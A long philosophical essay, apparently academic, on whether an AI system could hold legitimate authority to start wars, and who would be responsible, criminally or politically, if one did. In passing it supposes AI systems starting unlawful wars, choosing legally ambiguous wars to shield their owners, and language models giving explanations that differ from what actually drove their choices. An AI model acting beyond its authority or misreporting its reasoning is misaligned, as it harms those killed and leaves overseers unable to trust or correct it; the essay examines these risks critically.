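The best argument that a machine could hold legitimate authority over war comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the problem it addresses as how to justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The core of the conception is the normal justification thesis, which holds that someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to work out those reasons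 yourself.

Taxes are the standard example. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, but few could calculate it, so they do better by paying what a competent tax authority asks. The authority's directive replaces their own weighing of the reasons. The thesis does not require the authority to be human.

Citizens also have strong reasons not to kill unjustly, to help defend their neighbours, and not to waste lives in war. A bus driver in the reserves can't assess satellite photographs or a rival's intentions. If she would act on these reasons better by following the system than by judging for herself, the thesis implies that its directives bind her. But in judging for herself she would probably listen to her elected government, so the system has to improve on that too.

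An adviser that was always right about whether a war would be just and whether the state could win it would leave no doubts about competence. The implications would depend on what it advised.

If the AI advises that a war would be unjust, everyone already has a decisive reason not to fight, so following the advice can only help them, and the thesis clearly supports obedience. But the AI might instead advise that a war would be just and winnable, for example when a state could stop a massacre on another continent but would lose 5,000 of its own soldiers. Many people would think the state may intervene but doesn't have to. If they are right, the state can't decide whether to intervene just by knowing that the AI is right about justice and victory.

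The philosopher Stephen Darwall made a similar objection to Raz, using the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. The client would be foolish to ignore them but doesn't owe her obedience. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people may choose not to pursue financial gains, so the adviser is only recommending what to do if they want those gains. That reply saves Raz's thesis, but it implies that the war adviser also only makes recommendations, at least about any war that a state may decline to fight.

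Some wars may be morally required, such as a winnable defence against an enemy bent on extermination, and in those cases the thesis would support an order to fight. But to know which wars are required, the adviser would also have to be right about how many lives a province is worth and how much a country owes its allies. Calling it "always right" assumes that such questions have correct answers and that the machine's owners could agree on them.

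So the thesis supports a machine's power to veto a war much better than a power to start one. Even the veto should probably cover only a war's injustice and not its chances of success. Renic (2026) recalls in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. A system trained on the same evidence might have forbidden Ukraine to resist on the grounds that Ukraine would lose.

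People also need to be able to tell that the adviser is right, because Raz's theory requires that they be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. It is very demanding for a machine that decides on wars. Even if the machine had judged 20 wars correctly in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and few states consider 20 wars in a generation.

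Raz allows people to disregard a directive when it is clearly mistaken, but it can be hard for an official to tell whether a strange order from an AI system is a mistake. If the system orders an attack on a friendly neighbour, either it has detected something that everyone else missed or it has broken down, and a better record makes it harder for the official to tell which.

### Decisions a people should make for itself

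Raz adds that his thesis does not apply to matters where it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would choose for himself. He should still choose his own, even if some turn out badly.

War might seem to be a matter for a whole people to decide. Choosing whether to fight on or surrender, and what to give up to remain independent, shapes what kind of country they have. Even if a machine had correctly calculated for the Finns in 1939 how much territory was worth dying for, they would still have lost something by not deciding it themselves.

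But choosing bad friends mostly harms the person who chooses them, whereas a bad war kills people in other countries, and a country has no right to make its own mistakes when foreigners will die from them. The condition is therefore strongest where a people decides what to risk in its own defence, and it gives little protection to a government that wants to attack someone else. This again favours a veto, because a machine that reliably stopped unjust attacks would take away a freedom that nobody should have had.

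### Being right and being in charge

A retired admiral may see more clearly than the cabinet that a war is necessary. She can publish an article saying so, but if she orders a frigate to sail, the crew should refuse. Superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, even if their policies would demonstrably turn out better. Rost (2026) recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of assuming it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

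Thomas Christiano adapts a case from Bernard Williams that supports Estlund. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. George serves his own moral reasons best by doing as the Nazis direct, so the normal justification thesis seems to give them authority over him, which is absurd. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* likewise argues that the thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

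Nathan Adams's repair, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires more of the authority itself. It must be trustworthy enough, and it must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. A machine might earn trust, but it is much less clear what would count as its recognising a responsibility, since a language model can easily write that it does, whether or not it does.

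Estlund's objection is weaker than it first looks, because a defender of the machine can say who put it in charge. By assumption, the legislature did, whereas the admiral can't point to any such authorisation. Estlund therefore shows that skill alone is not enough, but leaves open whether skill combined with authorisation might be.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that legitimate rule requires more than authorisation. Its justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A Quaker and a general, for example, are unlikely to agree on which AI system best judges whether a war is just. They can more easily agree to settle their disagreement by a vote in which each counts equally.

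### Reasons for those who will fight

Those who will kill and die in a war can reasonably expect someone to tell them why. Rost distinguishes two versions of this demand. John Rawls held that political power needs a justification that citizens can follow. Jürgen Habermas held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A machine that explained itself perfectly could meet Rawls's standard but not Habermas's, because it would not be one of the citizens.

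*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic requirement of publicity, because they are so inscrutable. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) argues that people aren't collectively governing themselves if those who exercise power lack the authority to do so. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worried that "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, might lead to better decisions but leave people unable to take part in them or understand them. He was pessimistic about the remedies he considered, including human review and technology that enhances people's own abilities.

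*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that even correct decisions look arbitrary without reasons people can understand, and that the result becomes "governance by no one". Its argument concerns whether the public recognises a system's authority, which is separate from whether the system has any, since people might like a system that explains nothing and hate one that is well justified.

The objection that AI systems are inscrutable has also become more complicated, because language models now explain themselves fluently, but the reasons they write down may not be the ones that produced their choices. This may not matter for judging a particular war, since citizens can assess the argument on its merits and check whether the rival really did massacre civilians, but it matters a great deal for judging whoever decided to fight it. A government that invaded for oil while talking about human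 rights might by luck have fought a just war, but its citizens would want to know the real motive before trusting it with another.

If an AI system can give reasons for war that members of parliament can check, the members can adopt those reasons and vote for the war themselves. The system's authority would make a difference only when they couldn't follow or accept its reasons, and then it couldn't justify the war to the people fighting it either. Governments already keep intelligence secret from the people they send to fight, but ministers and usually some legislators can see it, so at least a few people who answer to the public have judged the case.

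Rost thinks the problem would be deepest with a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability. Existing theories of legitimacy assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens couldn't follow a superintelligent ruler's reasons, assess its record or tell when it was abusing its power, so several safeguards would fail together. Rost expects that careful design could limit such a system's scope, but that the problems of public justification and domination would need new theory. Today's models differ less from human minds, and an expert can still recognise when one makes a bad argument about, for example, a blockade.

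### Who pays for the war

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant gave a practical reason for letting citizens decide whether to go to war. They would hesitate because they would have to fight the war, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets or hunts, so he can go to war for trivial reasons and leave the diplomats to find a justification. A machine resembles this ruler in bearing none of the burdens of war, and it also has no pleasures to lose.

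Kant argued that the people who bear the burdens of war should decide whether to wage it, which counts against both monarchs and machines. He did not require the decider to suffer, so the objection that a machine cannot suffer misreads him. A system that gave the deaths of conscripts as much weight as their families do might start fewer wars than a president who is personally safe and wants to win an election.

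In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller makes a similar reply about killing in battle. Critics of autonomous weapons say that only a person can suffer for having killed, or risk her own life in doing so. Heller answers that soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive, and that bomber crews, artillery crews and drone pilots have long killed from a distance. He argues that the critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary human who sees accurately, reasons well and controls negative emotions.

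Much of this also applies to leaders. A president who orders air strikes takes no more physical risk than the drone crew. Anyone who rejects a machine because it lacks wisdom or compassion should compare it with the tired and angry leaders that countries sometimes have.

Other parts of Heller's argument don't apply to decisions about war. He says autonomous weapons don't really decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people have set, but a system told to pursue the national interest is a delegate rather than an instrument. He can also point to measurable skills, such as recognising a uniform. One company's software, for example, sorts photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Decisions about war can't be scored this way, because there is no set of known correct answers to check them against.

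Showing that machines judge better than leaders would defeat the objection that they are less competent, but it would not give any machine the authority to declare war. A mediocre president can give orders that a brilliant admiral can't, because voters chose the president for the job.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that replacing soldiers with machines reduces a state's casualties, which makes it easier for a democracy to go to war, although this objection also applies to most weapons of the past century. A state with an automated foreign ministry and an automated army would be the extreme case. Its citizens might lose so little at first that they would no longer have Kant's reason to hesitate, even if they had a vote.

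### Consent by referendum

Voters could give a machine the standing it lacks. Suppose a country approves the system in a referendum, after a long campaign, and can revoke that approval at any time in another referendum. The system would then have a more direct mandate for its wars than a president who starts one without asking the legislature. A voter might reasonably prefer the system because she trusts it more than she trusts either party in a quarrel, which is also why people agree to arbitration.

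This is the strongest reply to Estlund, but it doesn't satisfy Kant, who wanted consent to each war. Voters who approve the system in peacetime don't know whether it will later declare war to defend an ally or to seize a strait. They could instead vote on every war, which would return the decision to people and leave the machine as an adviser. In January 1938 the US House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against taking up the Ludlow Amendment, which would have required a referendum before Congress could declare war, except after an attack.

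General consent also becomes outdated. Ten years after the referendum, nobody under 28 would have voted in it, and armies recruit mostly from that group. A regular renewal vote would help, but leaving the system switched on would not renew consent, because silence counts as consent only under strict conditions. The philosopher A. John Simmons requires that everyone understand the silence as consent, that people know how and when to object, that objecting be easy, and that it not harm them too much. A country fighting a war that its machine started would probably fail the last two conditions.

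Another reason revocation has to work comes from Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Rost applies to AI. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. Voters would have real control over the system if they could stop it before a war began, but if they could only abolish it afterwards, they would be relying on its good behaviour for as long as each war lasted.

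A referendum may bind the people who hold it, but it can't make an unjust war against foreigners permissible. Human governments face the same limit, so it is not a special objection to machines. A referendum could at best give a machine about as much authority over war as an elected leader has, and only if voters understood what they were approving and could still revoke that authority.

### What forecasts do to judgement

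Voters and leaders could take the power back sensibly only if they could still judge wars well. Renic thinks even advisory systems would make them worse at this. He considers two principles that seem well suited to calculation. One forbids a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and the other forbids a limited strike likely to escalate into open war.

His first objection is that "success" has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A probability of success means nothing until someone chooses among these goals, and that choice is political. Morale and luck are also hard to put into a dataset.

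His second point is that a precise answer can distract leaders from a better question. During the Vietnam War, American officials relied on body counts and other statistics while neglecting Vietnam's history. In 2011, a prediction system would surely have forecast a quick NATO victory in Libya, and it would have been correct. But the Libyan state then collapsed, so asking who would govern the country would have been more useful than asking who would win.

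Both examples are persuasive about statistics, but people made those mistakes without AI, so they don't show that AI makes such mistakes more likely. The language models of 2026 can also do more than count tanks. If an official asked one how Libya might fall apart, its answer would probably include rival militias without much prompting. Renic's argument applies better to a tool that outputs a percentage than to one that can produce counterarguments to its user's views.

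Renic has a stronger point about action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. Football goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive, even when they would do better to stand still. Software that presents a leader with ranked military options may have a similar effect, because each option is something to do. Renic supports this with reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza that Kahn and colleagues doubt, so the evidence is weak. Designers could test for the effect fairly easily by giving some officials a list that includes waiting and others a list that doesn't, then counting how often each group recommends force.

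Such tools could arguably strengthen judgement instead. Commanders rely heavily on intuition when time is short, and intuition improves with practice and honest feedback. Software could help without choosing anything itself. It could let commanders rehearse many crises, clarify a confusing situation, or discard the least promising plans so that they can think properly about the rest. It could also warn a president that she has slept for only three hours and is reacting slowly.

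The two cases are compatible, since they mostly concern different uses. A tool that gives a leader practice in asking what a war is for should improve her judgement, while one that gives her a probability and a recommended strike may weaken it. The same software could do either, and a leader under pressure will be tempted to ask for the recommendation because it is quicker. Renic therefore wants governments to deliberately leave time in the process to consider legal and moral objections, even when this delays a decision.

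Full diplomatic automation would leave people with no practice in deciding whether to go to war. After 20 years, a country might have no minister who had ever made that decision, and voters with little experience of arguing about it. They would still have the legal right to revoke the system, but they would be poorly placed to judge whether to use it.

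## Who could be blamed for a war that a machine began

When a machine starts an unlawful war, the state that deployed it may owe reparation, but the money comes from taxpayers, many of whom had no part in the war. The relatives of the dead may also want to know who was at fault. They would usually look first to the leader who chose to go to war, but under full diplomatic automation no leader made that choice.

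People can be responsible for a war in different senses. Someone is causally responsible if her actions helped bring it about, morally responsible if she deserves blame for it, and criminally responsible if a court could convict her of a defined offence. People are often responsible in one sense but not another. In Deeks's border scenario, the Estonian soldier who tripped helped cause a firefight, but few people would blame him for it. An engineer who hid a failed safety test might deserve a lot of blame without having committed any crime that covers war.

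### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Normally a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that holding them responsible stops being fair when a machine learns, since it may behave in ways that neither could have predicted.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, its commander could not have known it would choose these, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

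The core of the argument has three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine chooses a harmful act, no human had enough of either.
3. The machine itself cannot be blamed.

If all three are true, nobody is to blame for the harm, even though it seems that somebody should be. This argument has produced a large literature about autonomous weapons. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) maps that literature and the proposed solutions.

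### Foreseeing a war

The second premise is less convincing for the start of a war than for Sparrow's aircraft. Nobody sends out an aircraft to bomb surrendering soldiers, but a Level 5 system has the power to start wars, so the leader who switches it on can hardly call a war unforeseeable. She may not know which war it will start, or when, but blame doesn't usually require that much foresight. For example, the owner of a dog that has bitten people before can be blamed when it bites again, even if she couldn't have predicted the victim.

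A leader who could do nothing in the last minute before an attack may still be to blame for having set up the system, because she may have had control at that earlier point. Similarly, a drunk driver can't steer properly at the moment of the crash, but people blame him because he chose to drink and then drive.

A leader who switched on such a system could best defend herself by saying she expected it to start only just wars. If she had good evidence for this, blaming her would be unfair. But testing can't yet provide such evidence, so a leader who switched on a Level 5 system in 2026 would be reckless and could be blamed. A gap in accountability would appear later, if tests became good enough for a careful leader to trust a system and it then started an unjust war anyway. So as the evidence of safety improves, there may be fewer people to blame for unjust wars, though hopefully there would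 also be fewer such wars.

The philosopher Seumas Miller (not Erskine's co-author) argues that unpredictability doesn't necessarily make a self-learning weapon unacceptable, provided its use is restricted. That may be right for a drone over an empty stretch of sea, but full diplomatic automation removes nearly every restriction.

Wars also last longer than air strikes. No one can recall a bomb once it has fallen, but by the first morning of a war the country's leaders know that it has begun and can offer a ceasefire. If they keep fighting for territory, that is their own decision, even if a machine started the war. It is harder to blame a leader who fights on only to protect her cities because the enemy refuses to stop. So the accountability gap mostly concerns how the war began, unless humans have also handed over its conduct to machines.

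The gap is harder to dismiss when many people each contribute a little. Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* combines this "problem of many hands" with the opacity of AI systems. Two hundred people might share the work of choosing the training data, writing the system's goals, approving its tests and voting for its budget. They could each act reasonably on what they know and still produce a terrible war for which no one deserves much blame.

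### Blaming the machine

Sparrow defended the third premise by arguing that an offender must be able to suffer from a punishment, and a machine can't suffer. Engineers could retrain or delete a system that had started a war, but that would be repair or disposal rather than punishment. *Responsibility Protraction with Remotely Controlled Combat Vehicles* gives the further reason that machines can't adjust their actions in light of a moral understanding of the situation. Language models can now discuss the ethics of a blockade quite well, but the moral reasons they give may not be what determines their actions, and a model that can't act on moral reasons is a poor candidate for blame.

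Even if a future system deserved blame, this wouldn't excuse the humans. When a general orders a massacre and a soldier carries it out, both can be fully to blame.

The practical danger is that leaders will blame the machine. Erskine and Miller worry that people who wrongly see AI systems as responsible agents will let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Erskine calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility. She wants designers to avoid giving advisory systems human traits, and she wants states to declare that a system's advice doesn't dilute leaders' responsibility. These measures are sensible for advisory systems, because the leader still decides. Under full automation, the declaration would be less convincing because it would hold the leader responsible for a decision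 she never made.

In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue that a machine's power should be limited because it can't be blamed. They say nothing should have freedom of action unless it can recognise the same freedom in others and face blame or punishment for violating it. There are good reasons to apply this rule to starting wars, but if a state breaks it, someone still has to work out whom to blame.

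### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, and that these can adapt to new technology. Some of these practices might even extend to machines. An inquiry could ask a diplomatic system why it began the war, and engineers could correct it. That might be enough after a delivery robot knocks someone over, but it seems inadequate after a war, because the victims' families would probably want an answer from someone who could feel ashamed.

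Peter Königs (2022) asks those who argue that the gap exists to explain more precisely when it occurs, and why anyone should worry if it does. He rejects the two main reasons for concern, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the ethics of fighting wars. His doubts are reasonable, because human wars leave gaps too. Historians have argued for more than a century about who was to blame for the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles provided for a trial of the German emperor, Wilhelm II, but the Netherlands, which had given him refuge, refused to hand him over.

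The worry about consequences is harder to dismiss for war than for most uses of AI. If a driverless car kills someone, an insurer can compensate the family and a regulator can take the cars off the road, even if no one deserves blame. States have no such regulator. Fear of disgrace or prison is one of the few things that might make a leader hesitate to start a war, and she would lose much of that fear if she could plausibly blame the software.

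### The crime of aggression

People could, in theory, go to prison for a war that a machine began. Article 8 *bis* of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* makes it a crime to plan, prepare, initiate or execute an act of aggression. An act of aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter, so a machine's declaration of war without any fighting would not count. A blockade or bombing could count even if no war was declared.

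The crime of aggression applies only to people "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. More than one person can hold such a position. A president whose system had started a war might argue that she did not hold one, because the machine was in control. This would be a poor defence if she had installed the system herself, since she was in control when she made the preparations. A successor who could not switch it off might have a better defence.

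The violation of the Charter must also be "manifest" by its character, gravity and scale. *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (Assembly of States Parties, 2023), which circulates a handbook for governments, explains that all three must be sufficient and that none is enough alone. A short firefight between robot patrols would be too small to qualify. A large intervention to stop a massacre might not qualify because of its character, since lawyers disagree about whether such wars are legal. A capable system could exploit this by choosing wars with a respectable legal argument, which would protect its owners from prosecution even if the wars were unwise.

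Finally, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Court's judges have interpreted the second part as requiring virtual certainty, so recklessness isn't enough. For aggression, the leader must know the facts that made the use of force unlawful, but the prosecutor needn't prove that she had assessed whether it was lawful.

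### Three leaders

Suppose a president wants a neighbour's gas fields. Her country's new diplomatic system has found a pretext and seized them in 19 out of 20 rehearsals. She installs it, and eight months later it invades. The case against her is strong. She prepared an act of aggression, held the right office, and knew that the neighbour had attacked nobody. The fact that software chose the date and gave the order shouldn't help her. Article 25 covers a leader who commits the crime through another person who isn't criminally responsible, and it would be strange if using a machine gave her more protection.

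Suppose the system had invaded in only 6 of the 20 rehearsals. If the president installed it because she wanted the gas fields, she still meant to cause the invasion, even though it was uncertain. But if she wanted a cheaper foreign ministry and accepted a 30% risk of war, she was only reckless. Two presidents could read the same test report and install the same system, and only one would be guilty. The prosecutor would have to prove what the president wanted, perhaps from her emails or what she told her cabinet.

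In another country, experts assure the prime minister that the system will use force only if an armed attack occurs. The system mistakes a naval exercise for an invasion and bombs the neighbour's ports for a week. The prime minister didn't intend an unlawful attack or know that one would follow. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes the required mental element, so he would probably be acquitted even if he was careless to trust the experts.

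Whether he could be blamed depends largely on what they told him. If they had said that the system would also bomb a reactor to prevent an attack that might come years later, and that this counted as self-defence, he would have known the facts and been wrong only about the law. A mistake about the law is generally no excuse, though he could argue that the violation wasn't manifest.

He could also become liable after the bombing began. If he learned on the second day that nobody had attacked, and ordered the fleet to continue, he would be executing an act of aggression with full knowledge. If he knew but let the system finish, the case would be harder, because the Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission.

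The last leader is a chancellor who inherits a system that has run for ten years. Her officials estimate a 3% chance each year that it will attack someone unlawfully. She worries but leaves it on because a rival has one too, and in her third year it invades a neighbour. She didn't plan the invasion, and a risk of about 11% over a four-year term is far below virtual certainty. If a law made her renew the system's authority every six months, each renewal would be an act she could be charged with, but she would still lack the intent.

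She seems morally worse than the prime minister, because she knew the risk and had years to switch the system off. Yet a court would probably acquit her too. This may be the most realistic of the three cases, since a system might run for decades and only one of the leaders in that time would have installed it.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes that they should have known their forces were committing, and civilian superiors liable if they consciously disregarded clear information about their subordinates' crimes. Both kinds of liability require that a subordinate committed a crime. A machine's invasion would not by itself meet that requirement, because the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons and crimes generally require intent and knowledge.

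### Which courts could try them

Even the president who wanted the gas fields might never be tried. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has had jurisdiction over aggression since July 2018, but unless the Security Council refers the case, it can't try aggression committed by nationals of states that haven't joined the court, or on those states' territory. The American Society of International Law observed in 2010 that this exclusion protected China, India, Indonesia, Russia and the United States.

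The Court can't necessarily try the leaders of its member states for aggression either. ICC Forum describes a dispute over whether it can try nationals of a member state that hasn't ratified the aggression amendments. On the "wide" view it can, if the victim state has ratified them and the attacking state hasn't opted out. The "narrow" view requires the attacking state to have ratified them too. When the members activated the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, they endorsed the narrow view. Britain and France are members but had not ratified the amendments when states reviewed them in July 2025, and the other seven nuclear-armed states aren't members. On the narrow view, the Court could therefore try the leader of a nuclear-armed state for aggression only after a Security Council referral, which five of those states can each veto.

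National courts have more freedom. About 30 countries had made aggression a crime before states agreed on the ICC's definition in 2010, according to the handbook the Assembly of States Parties circulates. But foreign courts can't try presidents, prime ministers or foreign ministers while in office, and lawyers disagree about how much protection remains afterwards. A leader's own courts don't face this obstacle, though they would normally have to wait until the leader lost power.

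States can also create a special tribunal, as the victors did at Nuremberg. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed an agreement to set one up for Russia's aggression. Bringing the defendants to court would be hard unless their country lost the war or changed its government.

### Developers, integrators and commanders

People lower down might have had better information than the leader. Developers may know from their own tests that a system tends to escalate, and if they hide this from the government, they deserve much of the blame. If they report it honestly and the government goes ahead, most of the blame shifts to the government. An essay on AIhub argues that whenever a system appears to decide something, humans have chosen its goals, permissions and limits. This helps identify whom to examine, but it mainly establishes causal responsibility, and the people who chose a system's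 goals may not have foreseen how it would act on them.

Developers would rarely meet the ICC's leadership requirement. After the Second World War, American tribunals acquitted the directors of Krupp and IG Farben, two German industrial firms, of crimes against peace, but convicted several of them of other crimes. But an AI company's chief executive might be more exposed to prosecution than an arms manufacturer. If she could secretly change the goals of the system that ran a state's foreign policy, she might well be in a position to direct that state's actions.

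Project managers, lawyers, security experts and others work between the developers and the politicians. They explain to the developers what ministers need, teach the ministers what the outputs mean, and fit the system into the state's existing procedures. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these people integrators and points out that when things go wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

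The revised version of *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without integrators. Senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an impending attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist, because an automatic contact suggestion had saved his number under an official's name. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone was suitable for planning an attack.

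An integrator's decisions can matter more than the developer's. The person who gives a diplomatic system access to the navy may be the last one who could have foreseen a war and prevented it. But Müller and colleagues also say that integrators may have little power. Politicians and generals can overrule them, and can dismiss those who work as outside consultants. An integrator who objects in writing and then connects the fleet on a minister's orders deserves less blame than the minister, though probably still some.

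It will also be hard to prove that an integrator did the job badly, because a first strike may never be shown to have been needless. An encryption failure is easier to identify because the enemy reads the messages.

The ICC can try only leaders for aggression, but some countries' laws also cover people below that level. Most states that criminalised aggression before 2010 did so without a leadership requirement, so a developer or an integrator who knowingly helped to prepare an invasion could in principle be tried in one of them.

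Military commanders must already exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI systems they didn't build, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development. If a diplomatic system ordered an invasion, the armed forces might still need a human chief to carry it out. He would know that no attack had provoked it, and he might have enough control over the military to satisfy the leadership clause. He could then be guilty of executing an act of aggression even though no human had ordered one. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted German field commanders of crimes against peace because they hadn't shaped policy, but that defence would be harder for him to make if no other human had shaped the policy either.

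The chief's position gives him a strong reason to refuse. A state that also automated its armed forces would lose both this safeguard and the most obvious person to prosecute.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

If blame is hard to assign after a war, a state could assign responsibility beforehand. Sienknecht calls this proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or a machine, that can't bear it. The proposal includes an AI oversight body to create the conditions for this. In the version in Erskine's submission, the body would bring together technical, legal, ethical and military experts to advise the people deciding on war. Sienknecht also wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so proxy responsibility isn't meant to permit full automation.

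Ship's captains already accept something like proxy responsibility. A captain answers for a collision that happens while she is asleep, partly because she accepted the command and could set the rules for the watch. A minister could likewise sign a public statement that she will answer for whatever the diplomatic system does, so that she couldn't later claim that supervising it had never been her job.

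Her signature wouldn't make her guilty of aggression, because a criminal court would still need proof of intent. Even with her signature, it would be unreasonable to blame her for a war if she had no power to stop the system or never saw the tests it failed. An advisory body has a similar weakness, because it can warn the government but not stop it. And if 12 experts share the responsibility, the problem of many hands returns on a smaller scale.

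Strict liability makes whoever switches the system on liable for the harm, however careful she was. Its main advantage is that it affects whether people do something dangerous as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, a leader who ran every recommended test could switch the system on without fear of liability, whereas strict liability would still give her a reason to leave it off.

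The rule would have to cover whoever keeps the system on, or it would not apply to the chancellor. Choosing a penalty is harder. No leader could pay for a war out of her own savings, and imprisoning someone who had done nothing wrong would be unjust. The remaining penalties, such as losing her office or her pension, seem small next to the harm, and they might encourage her to hide the machine's part in the war or to gamble on winning it.

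A state could instead make it a crime to recklessly give a machine the power to start a war, or to recklessly let it keep that power. As with drunk driving, the offence would be complete before anyone was hurt, so a court could act before the system started a war. The law would cover the chancellor, and also the prime minister if he had known of a serious risk and ignored it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that either of them wanted a war. The weakness is that the government proposing the system would probably also control the legislature that had to pass the law.

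### The moral crumple zone

A named person can easily become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

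In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture, and the software had not been designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and bore some of the blame, but she was also the easiest person to charge. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

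Petrov had a milder version of this experience, even though he had been right. His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log during the false alarm. He later said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people who had built the faulty warning system.

In an automated foreign ministry, the same treatment could fall on the night supervisor who had four minutes to cancel an ultimatum, or on a junior member of the oversight body. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the moral burden should stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Here that means the leaders who gave the machine its authority and those who chose to keep it running, so they should sign. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also leave a commander with dirty hands when using it would have spared civilians, so a leader who declined to sign might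 have to answer for that as well.

A person asked to sign for responsibility for the machine's wars should first have the information, time and understanding that a human decision for war requires, and be able to switch the system off without anyone's permission. They might then refuse to sign. If nobody in that position is willing to accept responsibility, the government has a good reason not to let the machine start a war.

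## What voters, parliaments and inquiries could still hold to account

A leader who is safe from prosecution can still lose her job over a war. Political accountability doesn't require a crime, or sometimes even fault. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned within days because he thought the minister in charge should go after a disaster on that scale. An official review later found no grounds for blaming the government for the invasion.

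This kind of accountability has four parts. People must know who took the decision, and that person must explain it. A forum, such as a parliament, an inquiry or the electorate, must be able to question and judge the explanation. A bad decision must also carry some sanction, usually loss of office. A state can have some of these parts without the rest. For example, everyone may know that a dictator chose a war, although nobody can make him explain it.

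Under full diplomatic automation, parliament would still sit and governments would still face elections, so the forum and the sanction would partly survive. The known decision-maker and the explanation are more at risk. Carrington's resignation suggests that a country can sanction ministers for a war they didn't choose, but people usually want more than a resignation. Britain's Iraq War inquiry is a good guide to what else they want.

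### What the Iraq Inquiry had to work with

Gordon Brown, then prime minister, announced the Iraq inquiry in 2009, and its chairman, the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016. He concluded that Britain had joined the invasion of March 2003 before exhausting the peaceful options, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Ministers had also presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty.

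The inquiry couldn't compel anyone to testify, but it heard more than 150 witnesses, including Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general in 2003, and Tony Blair, the prime minister at the time, who appeared twice. It also drew on some 150,000 government documents, including Cabinet minutes and Blair's private notes to President Bush. In one note, eight months before the invasion, Blair wrote, "I will be with you, whatever." The inquiry could also trace how the legal advice changed. On 7 March 2003 Goldsmith thought a further UN resolution would be the safest course, and a week later he had decided that Britain could lawfully fight without one.

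Goldsmith's final view depended on Iraq having committed further breaches of its duty to disarm, so he asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair did so the next day, but the inquiry could not establish on what basis. Human leaders can also leave a decision unexplained, but the inquiry knew that the missing explanation was Blair's and could hold its absence against him.

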